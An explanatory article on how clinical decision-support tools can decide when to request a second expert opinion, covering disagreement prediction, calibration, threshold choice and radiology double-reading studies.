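# When a decision-support tool should ask for a second opinion and when it should leave the case to the human

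## The choice a tool makes on each case

A decision-support tool is software that recommends an answer to a person, who makes the decision and is responsible for it. Hospitals use such tools to read medical images, and *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) names human resources, public services and criminal justice as other fields where they are common. A tool can also advise the person on whether to consult a colleague before deciding.

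Suppose a tool marks a small opacity in the right lung on a chest X-ray as abnormal, and a radiologist must decide whether to mention it in her report. She is the responsible decision-maker, the human who sees the tool's recommendation and makes the final decision. A colleague could also look at the X-ray, but he has a full worklist of his own. The tool can show its mark and leave the case with the radiologist. It can show its mark and request a second opinion, which is a judgement on the same X-ray from another human expert. Or it can withhold its mark so that she reads the image without it, which is called a handover.

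The radiologist signs the report whichever option the tool chooses. The choice changes what information she has and how many people spend time on the image. Leaving the case with her and handing it over each take one human reading. Asking for a second opinion takes two, and sometimes three, because any disagreement has to be settled. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018), a review of studies in which two radiologists read the same images, describes several ways of doing this. The readers may talk until they agree, or a third radiologist may rule on the specific point in dispute, which is called arbitration. Hospitals also differ in whether the second reader sees the first report. Second opinions can therefore take rather different amounts of work.

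### Two meanings of "abstain"

In machine learning, a model that abstains gives no answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong, so that a human expert can take the case. This is the handover in the X-ray example. But a tool that can request second opinions can also abstain from requesting one, and then its own answer stays on the screen. These two kinds of abstention have nearly opposite effects on human work. If a tool abstains from answering on 90% of cases, people judge those cases without its help. If it abstains from asking for a second opinion on 90% of cases, one person judges each of those cases with its recommendation in view, and only the remaining 10% take a colleague's time as well.

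What follows is mainly about abstention from asking. The phrase always appears in full or with its object, to distinguish it from a handover.

A handover makes sense where the tool's answer is likely to mislead, and a second opinion makes sense where another expert would probably see the case differently. Either condition can hold without the other. An X-ray taken at an odd angle may be unlike anything in the tool's training data but still easy for any radiologist to read. Hendrickx and colleagues treat such novelty as one of the two main grounds for withholding a prediction. Withholding the mark is sensible there, but calling in a colleague is unnecessary. In the reverse case, the tool is confident because most of the radiologists whose reports it learned from would call the opacity abnormal, while a chest specialist would recognise an old scar.

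In another arrangement, nobody reviews the tool's answer. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, ask which cases to give to the algorithm, and researchers working on learning to defer train systems to divide cases between software and people. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this "division of labor" from high-stakes settings in which a human makes every final decision. The radiologist who must sign works in one of those high-stakes settings.

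### Why not always ask, or never?

A tool that always asks for a second opinion can find few errors for the number of second readings it requires. Double reading is common in radiology, and Geijer and Geijer cite a survey in which Norwegian radiologists reported it for a third of all studies. Across the 46 articles in their review, the rate of discrepancy between readers ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting. At the low end, specialists in brain imaging reread 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors, or about one for every 270 second readings. Geijer and Geijer concluded that hospitals might do better to reserve systematic double reading for selected, high-risk types of examination.

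Those readings take radiologists' time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* (2025) put the United Kingdom's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. Over the previous five years, the number of complex scans had grown by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets them had grown by 3.9%. AI has not yet freed much time for second opinions. Three-quarters of departments use it, but among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters told the College that it had no effect on their workload.

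A second reading can also harm accuracy by adding false alarms. In a study of 100 chest X-rays tabulated by Geijer and Geijer, independent double reading raised the share of lung cancers found from 33% to 46%, but lowered the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 92% to 87%.

A tool that asked for a second opinion whenever it differed from the radiologist would send about a fifth of all chest X-rays to a colleague. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) compared commercial software's findings on 25,104 chest X-rays with reports that radiologists had already signed. The two differed on 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed all of these and kept 47 as clinically relevant misses. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, which is one confirmed miss for about every 150 reviews.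 The reviews took only about three seconds each, and under five hours in total, because most of the differences were plainly false or trivial, but a proper second opinion would take longer.

A tool that never asks for a second opinion will let through errors that a colleague would catch, some of them serious. Experts sometimes differ a great deal. The main application in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) is photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Raghu and colleagues report that on more than 20% of the images, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist. Sending home a patient who needed the referral is dangerous, because the disease is treatable early and can end in blindness. The paper also cites work on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues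 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Much of the disagreement between two experts is probably the same inconsistency that one expert shows when looking at a case twice.

More recent comparisons still find disagreement. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (2026) found that radiologists and other clinicians disagreed in 12% of 240 cases on whether the chest X-ray was normal. Agreement also depends on who the second reader is. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (2026) had radiologists sort 60 lung-screening scans into risk categories and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 between a chest specialist and the readers at a specialist hospital, but 0.28 between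 the same specialist and the readers at general hospitals.

Breast screening provides a rare direct count of the patients who can be missed when no second opinion is sought. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), adding a second radiologist, with a discussion where the two differed, raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. This meant 37 more cancers found and 148 more women called back for tests. Since about 2,900 mammograms had to be read twice to find each extra cancer, the result can be used to argue for a second reader or against the expense of one.

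A tool that always asks for a second opinion, or never does, makes no use of the fact that experts disagree more on some cases than on others. Raghu and colleagues argue that some cases contain features that make experts diverge, which allows a tool to predict disagreement. If disagreement were random, a tool could do no better than choose cases at random. Radiologists already do something similar when they decide which cases to show a colleague. Geijer and Geijer include two Norwegian studies in which the first reader chose which scans a colleague should check, and the check led to clinically important changes in 9% of 1,023 chest scans and 14% of 1,071 abdominal scans. A tool's requests should therefore be compared with radiologists' own choices, as well as with always asking and never asking.

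Disagreement among doctors can mark a case as hard without meaning that they all got it wrong. Raghu and colleagues show two retinal images. Every doctor gave the first the lowest grade, meaning no disease, while the grades for the second varied widely. When doctors then discussed each image and agreed on a single grade (the adjudicated grade, the best available stand-in for the truth), both images received the lowest grade, so some doctors had graded the second correctly from the start. Doctors can also agree on a wrong grade, and a rule based on disagreement cannot detect that error.

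### The numbers that describe a disagreement model

To choose case by case, the tool needs to estimate the probability that an expert would disagree with its recommendation or with another expert's judgement. This estimate is called the predicted disagreement. The tool requests a second opinion when the predicted disagreement exceeds a set level, the asking threshold. Several statistical terms describe how good such estimates are. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines them for predictions of disease, and the same definitions apply to predictions of disagreement. In the invented examples below, an X-ray is "disputed" if a second radiologist would disagree with the first.

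A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a model gives each of 200 X-rays a 30% chance of being disputed. If about 60 of them are disputed, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are, the true rate is 15%, and a tool that asks for a second opinion above a 20% threshold will have sent all 200 X-rays to a colleague when it should have sent none of them.

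The base rate is the share of cases that are disputed. If it is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 X-rays are disputed and 900 are not. The detection rate is the share of disputed cases that the model flags. If it flags 70 of the 100, the detection rate is 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of undisputed cases that it flags. If it flags 90 of the 900, the false-alarm rate is 10%. Medical papers call the detection rate sensitivity, and instead of the false-alarm rate they report specificity, the share of undisputed cases that the model doesn't flag, which is 90% here. At these rates, the colleague receives 160 requests, and 70 of them, or 44%, concern a real disagreement.

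The same model might also be used at a clinic where only 2% of X-rays are disputed, which is in line with the 1–3% that Topff and colleagues cite for radiologists reading an everyday mix of cases. If its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 X-rays it flags 14 of the 20 disputed ones and 98 of the 980 undisputed ones. Only one request in eight is then worth the colleague's time, so a radiologist at this clinic could reasonably come to regard the model's requests as noise.

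Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises a model across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Say two disputed X-rays score 0.6 and 0.3, and three undisputed ones score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a disputed X-ray with an undisputed one, and the disputed one scores higher in all but one (0.3 against 0.4), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The best of the retinal models that Raghu and colleagues trained to predict disagreement between doctors reached 0.78.

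A model can have a high AUC and still give inaccurate probabilities, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. Their worked example, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. That error may be harmless when the model is used to rank a queue, but a rule that compares each probability with a fixed threshold needs accurate probabilities.

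### Where the question came from

The older idea is to let a tool withhold its answer. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, gave a character-reading machine a "rejection channel". The machine rejected a character when even its best guess was too improbable, and the character then went for a rescan or to a human inspector. In 1970, then at IBM, Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. Whether to involve a second human is a much newer question in machine learning. In 2019 Raghu and colleagues studied when to ask for a second opinion, with doctors making every judgement and software predicting only where they would differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues added the question of whom to ask in 2022. In their version, the tool gives the first opinion and the software looks for an expert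 likely to disagree with it, requesting no second opinion if it finds none.

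## The rule that asks only when some expert is likely to disagree

Before a hard decision, people in many organisations look for a colleague who is likely to see the matter differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way for a decision-support tool to do the same. A tool that learns from the past judgements of many experts recommends roughly what the group would say, which hides the experts who would have said something else. Their method is meant to find those experts, and it has two versions.

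### A separate model for each expert

Suppose experts call each image positive or negative. The simpler version of the method trains one model per expert, using only the images that expert has judged. Each model estimates the probability that its expert would call a new image positive. The models need to be well calibrated because the rule compares their estimates. If one radiologist's model gave estimates that were 15 percentage points too low on every image, she would look like a dissenter whenever the tool recommended "positive".

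Without a threshold, the rule always picks an expert. It picks the one with the lowest probability of saying "positive" when the tool recommends "positive", and the one with the highest when the tool recommends "negative". Suppose the tool recommends "positive" and six experts have estimated probabilities of saying "positive" that range from 0.93 to 0.99. The rule would still pick the expert at 0.93, who has only an estimated 7% chance of contradicting the tool.

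A threshold removes pointless requests of this kind. Write p for an expert's estimated probability of saying "positive" and τ for the threshold. The rule first collects the experts who fall on the other side of the threshold from the tool:

- if the tool recommends "positive", every expert with p below τ;
- if the tool recommends "negative", every expert with p above τ.

The rule then selects the expert who is furthest across. If no expert is across, the set is empty and the tool does not ask for a second opinion.

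Here is an invented case with six experts, in which the tool recommends "positive" and the threshold is 0.5.

| Expert | Probability of saying "positive" | Predicted disagreement with the tool's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| F | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Only F's probability of agreeing with the tool is below 0.5, so the tool asks F for a second opinion. A colleague picked at random would contradict the tool 32% of the time, so choosing F nearly doubles the chance of getting a different answer. If F's probability were 0.58 instead of 0.38, nobody would be below 0.5 and the tool would ask nobody. Without the threshold, it would choose E, who would probably agree with it.

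The experts may still disagree in the changed case, even though the tool doesn't ask for a second opinion. If the six judged independently, the chance that at least one of them would say "negative" is 92% in the original case and 88% after the change. The rule considers each expert separately and asks only if one of them is more likely than not to disagree. Six experts can each be fairly likely to agree while the chance that at least one disagrees is high.

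### One shared model and the pull of each expert

Training a separate model for each expert requires many past judgements from each of them, and a radiologist who joined the department last month has hardly any. The other version of the method trains a single model on everyone's judgements. It then estimates how the model's prediction for the new image would change if one expert's past judgements were given slightly more weight.

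Training a model means finding the parameters that minimize the loss, its total error on past judgements. Normally each judgement has the same weight. Up-weighting an expert means multiplying the loss on each of her judgements by 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, and fitting the model again. Her influence on the predicted probability of "positive" for the new image is the derivative of that probability with respect to ε, or the rate at which it changes, at ε = 0. A negative influence means that giving her more weight would lower the probability.

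Refitting the model for every expert would be slow, but statisticians have a shortcut called an influence function. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a companion paper which De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) later published in *Management Science*, sets out the calculation. In simplified notation,

influence of an expert = −(∇p)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss summed over the expert's judgements, and it gives the direction in which those judgements push the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and measures how strongly the rest of the data counteract that push. ∇p converts a change in the parameters into a change in the prediction for this image.

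For example, if the six experts above each judged the same number of near-identical images, and called them positive at the rates in the table, a model that gives every image the same probability of "positive" would predict the average rate, 0.68. Counting F's judgements twice would lower the prediction to 0.64. In this model, an expert's influence is her own rate minus the average, divided by six, so F's is about −0.05 and A's about +0.04.

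When the tool recommends "positive", an expert's influence opposes the recommendation if it is negative and supports it if it is positive. Zero therefore looks like a natural threshold. The tool would ask the expert whose influence most strongly opposes its recommendation, and would ask nobody if no expert's influence opposed it.

However, with a threshold of exactly zero, the tool would almost always request a second opinion. When the total loss is at its minimum, the gradients from all the experts' judgements sum to zero, ignoring any penalty term added in training. The experts' influences on any prediction then also sum to zero, so if one expert raises it, at least one other must lower it. In the changed case, where F's rate is 0.58, the separate models produce no request, but four of the six experts still have a negative influence. E's negative influence is the largest, so with a zero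 threshold the tool would request a second opinion from E, who calls such images positive 55% of the time.

The tool therefore needs a minimum influence some way from zero, and the right value isn't obvious. Influence measures how an expert differs from her colleagues, not how likely she is to contradict the tool. She can be less inclined than they are to agree with a prediction of 0.97 and still call nearly every such image positive. A hospital would have to look at past cases to learn what size of influence goes with real disagreement. A rule for requesting second opinions has to estimate inconsistency, but the companion paper uses influence to find cases on which experts are consistent, and the researchers write in a footnote that they "abstain from estimating inconsistency".

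### The experiment on 98 images

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried both versions on 98 cases from colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument. Six physicians judged each case, for a total of 588 assessments, and they did not all agree on 66% of the cases. That share is high partly because the panel was large. If each of the six physicians dissented independently on one case in six, the share would be the same.

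The physicians rated the quality of images and did not diagnose disease. Their ratings come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Quality Assessment of Digital Colposcopies* (2017), a set of 287 images from a university hospital in Caracas. The physicians used a scale from poor to excellent, which the dataset reduces to "bad" and "good", so a disagreement meant that one found an image good enough and another did not. The experiment can show whether software can predict who will dissent, but not whether asking that person leads to better medical decisions.

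The separate models picked a suitable dissenter with an accuracy of 0.64, and the influence version with 0.72. For comparison, a doctor picked at random would dissent on between a sixth and a half of the disputed images if the tool sided with the majority. Both versions therefore seem to have learned something about individual doctors.

We can be much less sure that the influence version is really better. The comparison covers about 65 images, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.72 is roughly five images. With so few, each figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a gap of 8 could easily be luck. It would make sense for the shared model to do better, though. The dataset lists 62 measurements per image, such as the area covered by reflections. A separate model has to learn how these relate to one doctor's judgements from at most 98 examples, while the shared model has up to 588.

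A more serious limit is that the experiment scored only images on which the doctors disagreed, so it measured whether the method names the right doctor when someone disagrees. On the other 33 or so images, all six doctors agreed. A method that requested a second opinion on every one of those would have received the same 0.64 or 0.72 as one that requested none. The experiment therefore did not test whether the rule refrains from asking when it should, which is the purpose of the threshold. The paper doesn't report calibration either.

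### One threshold doing two jobs

In the version with separate models, the tool uses the same threshold τ for its own recommendation and for identifying likely dissenters. It recommends "positive" when its predicted probability exceeds τ, and it counts an expert as a likely dissenter if her probability falls on the other side of τ. This is harmless when τ is 0.5, since an expert then counts as a likely dissenter when she is more likely than not to disagree.

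But many medical tools should not use a threshold of 0.5. If missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, a hospital might have its tool recommend "positive" at any probability above 0.2. Suppose the tool recommends "positive" for an image that one expert has a 25% chance of calling positive. She would contradict the tool three times out of four, but the rule doesn't count her as a dissenter because 0.25 is above 0.2. If the tool recommends "negative" for another image that an expert has a 22% chance of calling positive, the rule requests her opinion, even though she would agree with the tool nearly four times out of five.

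Here the tool's threshold for asking is an 80% predicted chance of disagreement when it recommends "positive" and 20% when it recommends "negative". One can defend the direction of this difference, since a hospital that fears missed disease may well want a second opinion more readily before it clears a patient. But its size is hard to defend, because it comes from the classification threshold, which somebody chose to reflect the harm of a missed disease compared with a false alarm. The asking threshold should also depend on how much of a colleague's time a request takes and how often that colleague would correct a mistake. The two thresholds need separate values, because a hospital that hired three more radiologists might want more second opinions but would have no reason to change which images the tool calls positive.

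### Why the lowest of six estimates is usually too low

The rule acts on the lowest estimate of how likely an expert is to agree with the tool, and that estimate is often the lowest because it is wrong. Suppose that all six experts would probably agree, but that each expert's model has a 10% chance of wrongly putting her below the threshold. One such error is enough to trigger a request. If the errors are independent, the tool makes an unnecessary request in 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of such cases.

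The figure rises with the number of experts, from 27% with three to 72% with twelve, so a large hospital would get many more unnecessary requests than a small clinic that used equally good models. The models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since an unusual image may mislead all of them at once. This would lower the figure for six experts to between 10% and 47%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The same thing happens when a tool chooses the expert who looks most likely to disagree. Suppose each of six experts has a 70% chance of saying "positive", and the estimates scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 0.16. Each estimate has about a 10% chance of falling below 0.5,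 but the lowest of the six will average about 0.50. The chosen expert therefore appears, on average, to have about a 50% chance of disagreeing when the true chance is 30%.

Calibrating each model separately does not necessarily fix this. Among all the images that F's model scores at 0.38, F may call 38% positive. But if the other five models score one of those images above 0.9, F's low score is more likely than usual to be wrong, and F's model doesn't use the other models' scores. Checking calibration on the selected estimates alone, by measuring how often the experts the rule selected actually disagreed, would be more informative.

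Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls extreme estimates back towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the worked example, the average probability of saying "positive" is 0.68. If the tool moved every estimate halfway towards that average, F would rise from 0.38 to 0.53, and the tool would ask nobody. Halfway is arbitrary. The right amount depends on how much of the spread between experts is real and how much is noise in the models, which a hospital could estimate from past judgements. The correction should be strong where experts have few past judgements.

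### Is the likeliest dissenter the right person to ask?

Even if the estimates were perfect, F might be a poor choice, because some people disagree a lot without being right. The most useful expert contradicts the tool when it is wrong and agrees with it when it is right, and a high predicted disagreement doesn't show whether F does this. If F is reluctant to call anything positive, F's "negative" adds little. F's agreement with a positive call would be more informative, because F rarely makes one.

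Breast screening provides some evidence on pairing readers with different general tendencies. In *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) modeled individual radiologists statistically, using about 3.2 million screening examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. They simulated different ways of pairing the radiologists and counted a mammogram as flagged if either reader found it abnormal. Pairing radiologists with opposite tendencies did not find significantly more cancers than random pairing in any of the three countries. Pairing those with similar false-alarm rates reduced the share of cancer-free mammograms flagged, from 4.74% to 4.50% in Sweden and from 8.30% to 8.03% in Norway, without significantly changing the number of cancers found. In each country's simulation of 1.46 million examinations,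 this meant around 3,500 fewer cancer-free women were flagged.

This counts against seeking out disagreement for its own sake, but it isn't decisive against the rule of De-Arteaga and colleagues, which picks an expert separately for each image. In the model that Gommers and colleagues fitted, the chance that a reader flags a mammogram depends on the sum of the reader's general tendency to flag and the mammogram's difficulty. The model therefore can't represent a radiologist who is especially good at one kind of image, such as mammograms of dense breasts. Such differences between radiologists would make a well-chosen second opinion valuable.

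In the model, if such differences are small, the radiologist least likely to agree when a tool calls a cancer-free mammogram abnormal is always the one who flags the fewest healthy women. The rule would send all those requests to that radiologist, who would soon have too many to read. A hospital could check for this before using the rule by counting how often it picks each expert on past cases.

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, people who could choose to see second opinions followed wrong AI advice less often. They didn't reject more of the correct advice, as long as the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The researchers conjecture that peers who usually agree with the AI seldom mislead people when the AI is right. If they're right, a rule that always picks the expert most likely to disagree picks the kind of adviser most likely to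 talk people out of a good answer. The asking threshold limits how often this happens, which is another reason it matters whether the threshold works.

### Work since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a later test of the rule, either on new data or with a score that includes the cases where the tool should not request a second opinion. Research on choosing among several experts has grown, but nearly all of it is about learning to defer, in which the system picks the expert most likely to be correct and that expert's answer replaces the tool's.

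*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) estimates the probability that each expert is correct, and its results also bear on how to estimate disagreement for several people at once. In one common design, a single model divides a total of 1 among all the possible answers and all the experts. It then calculates each expert's probability of being correct by dividing that expert's share by the total share left for the answers. Suppose three experts have true probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. If the model makes the best expert's share too large by 0.05, that expert's estimated probability becomes 1.13, which is impossible, and the next expert's rises from 0.70 to 0.83. Giving each expert a separate scoring function prevents an error in one expert's estimate from affecting the others, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs in practice.

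More experts can also make training harder. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trained an image classifier alongside simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on five species, 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Each added expert made the panel more capable, but the accuracy of the whole system fell. During training, the experts and the possible answers share one total of probability. With six experts who are each 80% accurate, a correct answer with a probability of 0.90 shrinks to 0.16 and a rival at 0.10 shrinks to 0.02, which makes them much harder for the classifier to tell apart. For each training example, their remedy counts only the expert in whom the model has most confidence among those who answered correctly.

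Other recent papers address practical obstacles that the rule would also face. The colposcopy data had six judgements on every image, which few hospitals could supply. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) trains a system with at most one expert query per example, and in its experiments accuracy stayed comparable to training with every expert's answer. A tool might also consult more than one person. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) varies the number consulted with the difficulty of the case and the cost of asking. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) selects a group of experts, gives each a shortlist of answers and typically takes the majority's choice.

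*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (October 2026) comes closer to a second opinion. In ordinary learning to defer, a system that consults an expert must use the answer unchanged. In this paper, the system can learn to correct the answer. The paper also includes a fee for each consultation, which may differ between experts, while the rule of De-Arteaga and colleagues includes none. But the software makes the correction, whereas a hospital would leave the radiologist to weigh her colleague's answer against the tool's.

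## Estimating the probability of disagreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues' rule uses a separate estimate for each expert, but many hospitals have only a few readings per image, from whoever was on duty. These hospitals can still estimate the probability that two judgements of a case would differ. Before training a model to do this, they have to decide whose judgements to compare.

### Whose disagreement?

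To predict disagreement between two experts, a hospital needs past cases that at least two people read independently. Routine work often lacks such cases, because only one radiologist reads the image and signs the report. Data on disagreement between an expert and the tool are easier to collect, since any case that one expert has judged becomes a training example once the tool has run on it. But the expert should have judged the case without seeing the tool's answer, and the data go out of date when the vendor updates the tool.

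A model of disagreement with the tool must also account for what the tool recommended. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software reported a clot, male radiologists overrode it in 18.0% of cases and female radiologists in 11.6%. When it reported none, both groups overrode it in at most 4% of cases.

Adjudicated answers are the most expensive to collect. Raghu and colleagues had them for only a small set of retinal photographs, each judged by a panel of three doctors. The labels in public datasets are not reliable enough to replace them. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each checked 120 images from each of two large collections, and each agreed with less than 60% of the labels.

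The best target for the asking rule depends partly on how the responsible decision-maker uses the tool. If experts give yes-or-no answers independently of each other and of the tool, the share who would contradict the tool determines how often two of them would disagree.

| Experts who would contradict the tool | Chance that two experts disagree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |
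| 90% | 18% |

In the bottom row, a rule based on disagreement with the tool would request a second opinion. But the radiologist would probably reject the tool's answer on her own, and a colleague would then most likely agree with her. The request is useful only if she tends to accept whatever the tool shows, and in that case a handover would take less work. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *CheXthought*. They suggest sending cases with high predicted disagreement between radiologists to a more experienced reader. When predicted disagreement between radiologists and the AI is high, they would not use the AI's output as a main basis for the decision.

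Disagreement between experts seems the better target to predict when a radiologist forms her own view, though it isn't the same as error. Ideally, a hospital would predict when her answer would differ from an adjudicated one, but few hospitals could adjudicate enough cases to train a model. Raghu and colleagues made a reasonable compromise by training on disagreement between doctors and keeping the adjudicated images for testing.

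### From several grades to one score

Raghu and colleagues define the disagreement score of an image as the chance that two grades, drawn at random from those the doctors gave it, will differ. If pₗ is the share of doctors who gave grade l, then

disagreement score = 1 − Σ pₗ²

because pₗ² is the chance that both draws are l. If three doctors give grades of 1, 1 and 3, the score is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44. For yes-or-no answers the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), which produced the right-hand column of the table above. This is twice the variance, p(1 − p), that *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses for the same purpose.

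The score is too low for small panels because both draws can pick the same doctor, which always counts as agreement. If two doctors grade an image and disagree, the score is 0.5, even though the only pair of doctors disagrees. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) includes a measure that gives the share of actual pairs that disagree. For n doctors, this measure equals the score above multiplied by n/(n − 1).

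The correction makes little difference for large panels. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten pathologists judged the same 60 slides. They disagreed in 24.3% of the 2,700 pairs of judgements, while the uncorrected score, which comes from drawing at random from their answers, would be 21.8%. With only two doctors per case, the uncorrected score is half what it should be.

Neither version accounts for how far apart the grades are. The eye-disease scale runs from 1, no disease, to 5, the most advanced stage. Grades of 1, 1 and 2 have the same disagreement score as grades of 1, 1 and 5, but their variances are 0.22 and 3.56. Variance may be the better measure where a large difference is much more dangerous than a small one. The choice mattered little for the retinal images. A model that Raghu and colleagues trained on variance predicted disagreement with an AUC of 77.3%, and the best one trained on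 disagreement reached 78.1%.

### Why a good classifier can misjudge disagreement

One way to estimate the score, the classifier route, is to train a classifier to predict how doctors' grades will be distributed, then apply the formula to its output. If it predicts that 70% of doctors will give grade 1 and 30% grade 2, the score is 0.42. The other way, the direct route, is to train a model on whether doctors disagreed about past images, so that it estimates disagreement without predicting any grades.

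A disagreement score can be calculated from a classifier's predicted distribution of grades, but Raghu and colleagues prove that this method goes wrong when doctors have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose two equally common groups of patients have photographs that look identical. Doctors know the histories, and 90% of them would diagnose the disease in one group but only 10% in the other. Within either group, two doctors disagree 18% of the time. The classifier cannot tell the groups apart, so it correctly predicts that half of all doctors will diagnose the disease, which gives a disagreement score of 50%. A model trained directly on past disagreements would learn that two doctors disagree on 18% of such photographs.

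The error comes from the order of the steps. The classifier route averages over patients who look alike and then applies the formula, while the direct route applies the formula to each patient and then averages. Write U for the formula, Y for the grade a doctor gives, o for everything the doctor knows and x for the part that the model receives. Then

E[ U(E[Y | o]) | x ] ≤ U(E[Y | x])

with the direct route on the left and the classifier route on the right. This is Jensen's inequality, which holds for any concave function, meaning one whose graph bends downwards as 2p(1 − p) does. Applying such a function to an average gives at least as much as averaging its values. The classifier route therefore overstates disagreement whenever the missing information would change doctors' answers.

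The size of the error in the disagreement score is the sum of the variances of each grade's probability among patients who look alike. In the example, the probability of a diagnosis is 0.4 above or below its average, so its variance is 0.16. The probability of no diagnosis has the same variance, so the error is 0.32, the difference between 50% and 18%.

If the error were the same for every case, the ranking of cases would still be correct, and a hospital could subtract the error. But the error can vary so much between cases that the ranking disappears. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each case is a number o drawn from one of the curves, and doctors have to say which curve it came from. They answer "+1" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵒ).

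At o = 2 this probability is 0.982, so the disagreement score is 2 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.035, and doctors nearly always agree. At o = 0.1 the probability is 0.55 and the score is about 0.495. But the model receives only the absolute value of o. A 2 is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so the classifier predicts that doctors will split evenly, which gives a score of 0.5. The same happens at every other value, so the classifier route cannot rank the cases. The direct route gives the correct score for every case, because doctors disagree exactly as often at −o as at +o.

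Missing information is seldom so symmetrical in practice. When Raghu and colleagues trained models on more complicated mixtures of bell curves, the classifier route did better than chance, with AUCs from 56.0% to 69.1%, but the direct route reached 63.4% to 74.6%. They also tested blurred photographs, with simulated labels that were less reliable for blurrier images. Nothing was hidden from the model in this test, but the direct route still did better, scoring 88.0% against 75.8% on house numbers and 85.3% against 79.1% on pictures of animals and vehicles, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation. The two kinds of model appeared to rely on different features of the images, and part of the advantage may come from training a model directly on what one wants to predict.

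### Results on the retinal photographs

For the retinal images, predicting disagreement directly reached an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary classifier and 76.6% for a strengthened one. The strengthened classifier is the fairest comparison, and the direct model's advantage over it is 1.5 percentage points. To strengthen the classifier, Raghu and colleagues took the features it computes just before its final output, trained a small network on them using only images with several grades, and calibrated the probabilities. They built the direct model on the same features because too few images had more than one grade to train a large network.

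A hospital that already has a good classifier might need only a small additional model, if the vendor gives access to the classifier's internal features. A version that used the classifier's final outputs instead of those features reached 75.9%.

A more important test used the adjudicated images, which typically had more than ten individual grades each, mostly from specialists. The models had to predict when the majority of the individual grades would differ from the adjudicated grade. The models trained directly on disagreement reached an AUC of about 81%, compared with 78% to 79% for the classifiers. For images on which the majority saw no disease, where a mistake might send a sick patient home, the AUCs were about 85% against 80% to 81%. The gap was smaller for the question of whether the patient needed a specialist (86.2% against 84.2% to 85.5%).

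Raghu and colleagues also ranked the adjudicated images by how far the individual grades lay from the adjudicated grade on average, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings. The best direct model had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they ranked the images using only the grades of a few doctors drawn at random for each image. The correlation was 0.46 with two doctors, 0.64 with four and 0.68 with five. The direct models ranked the images about as well as five doctors' grades did, and the classifiers about as well as four.

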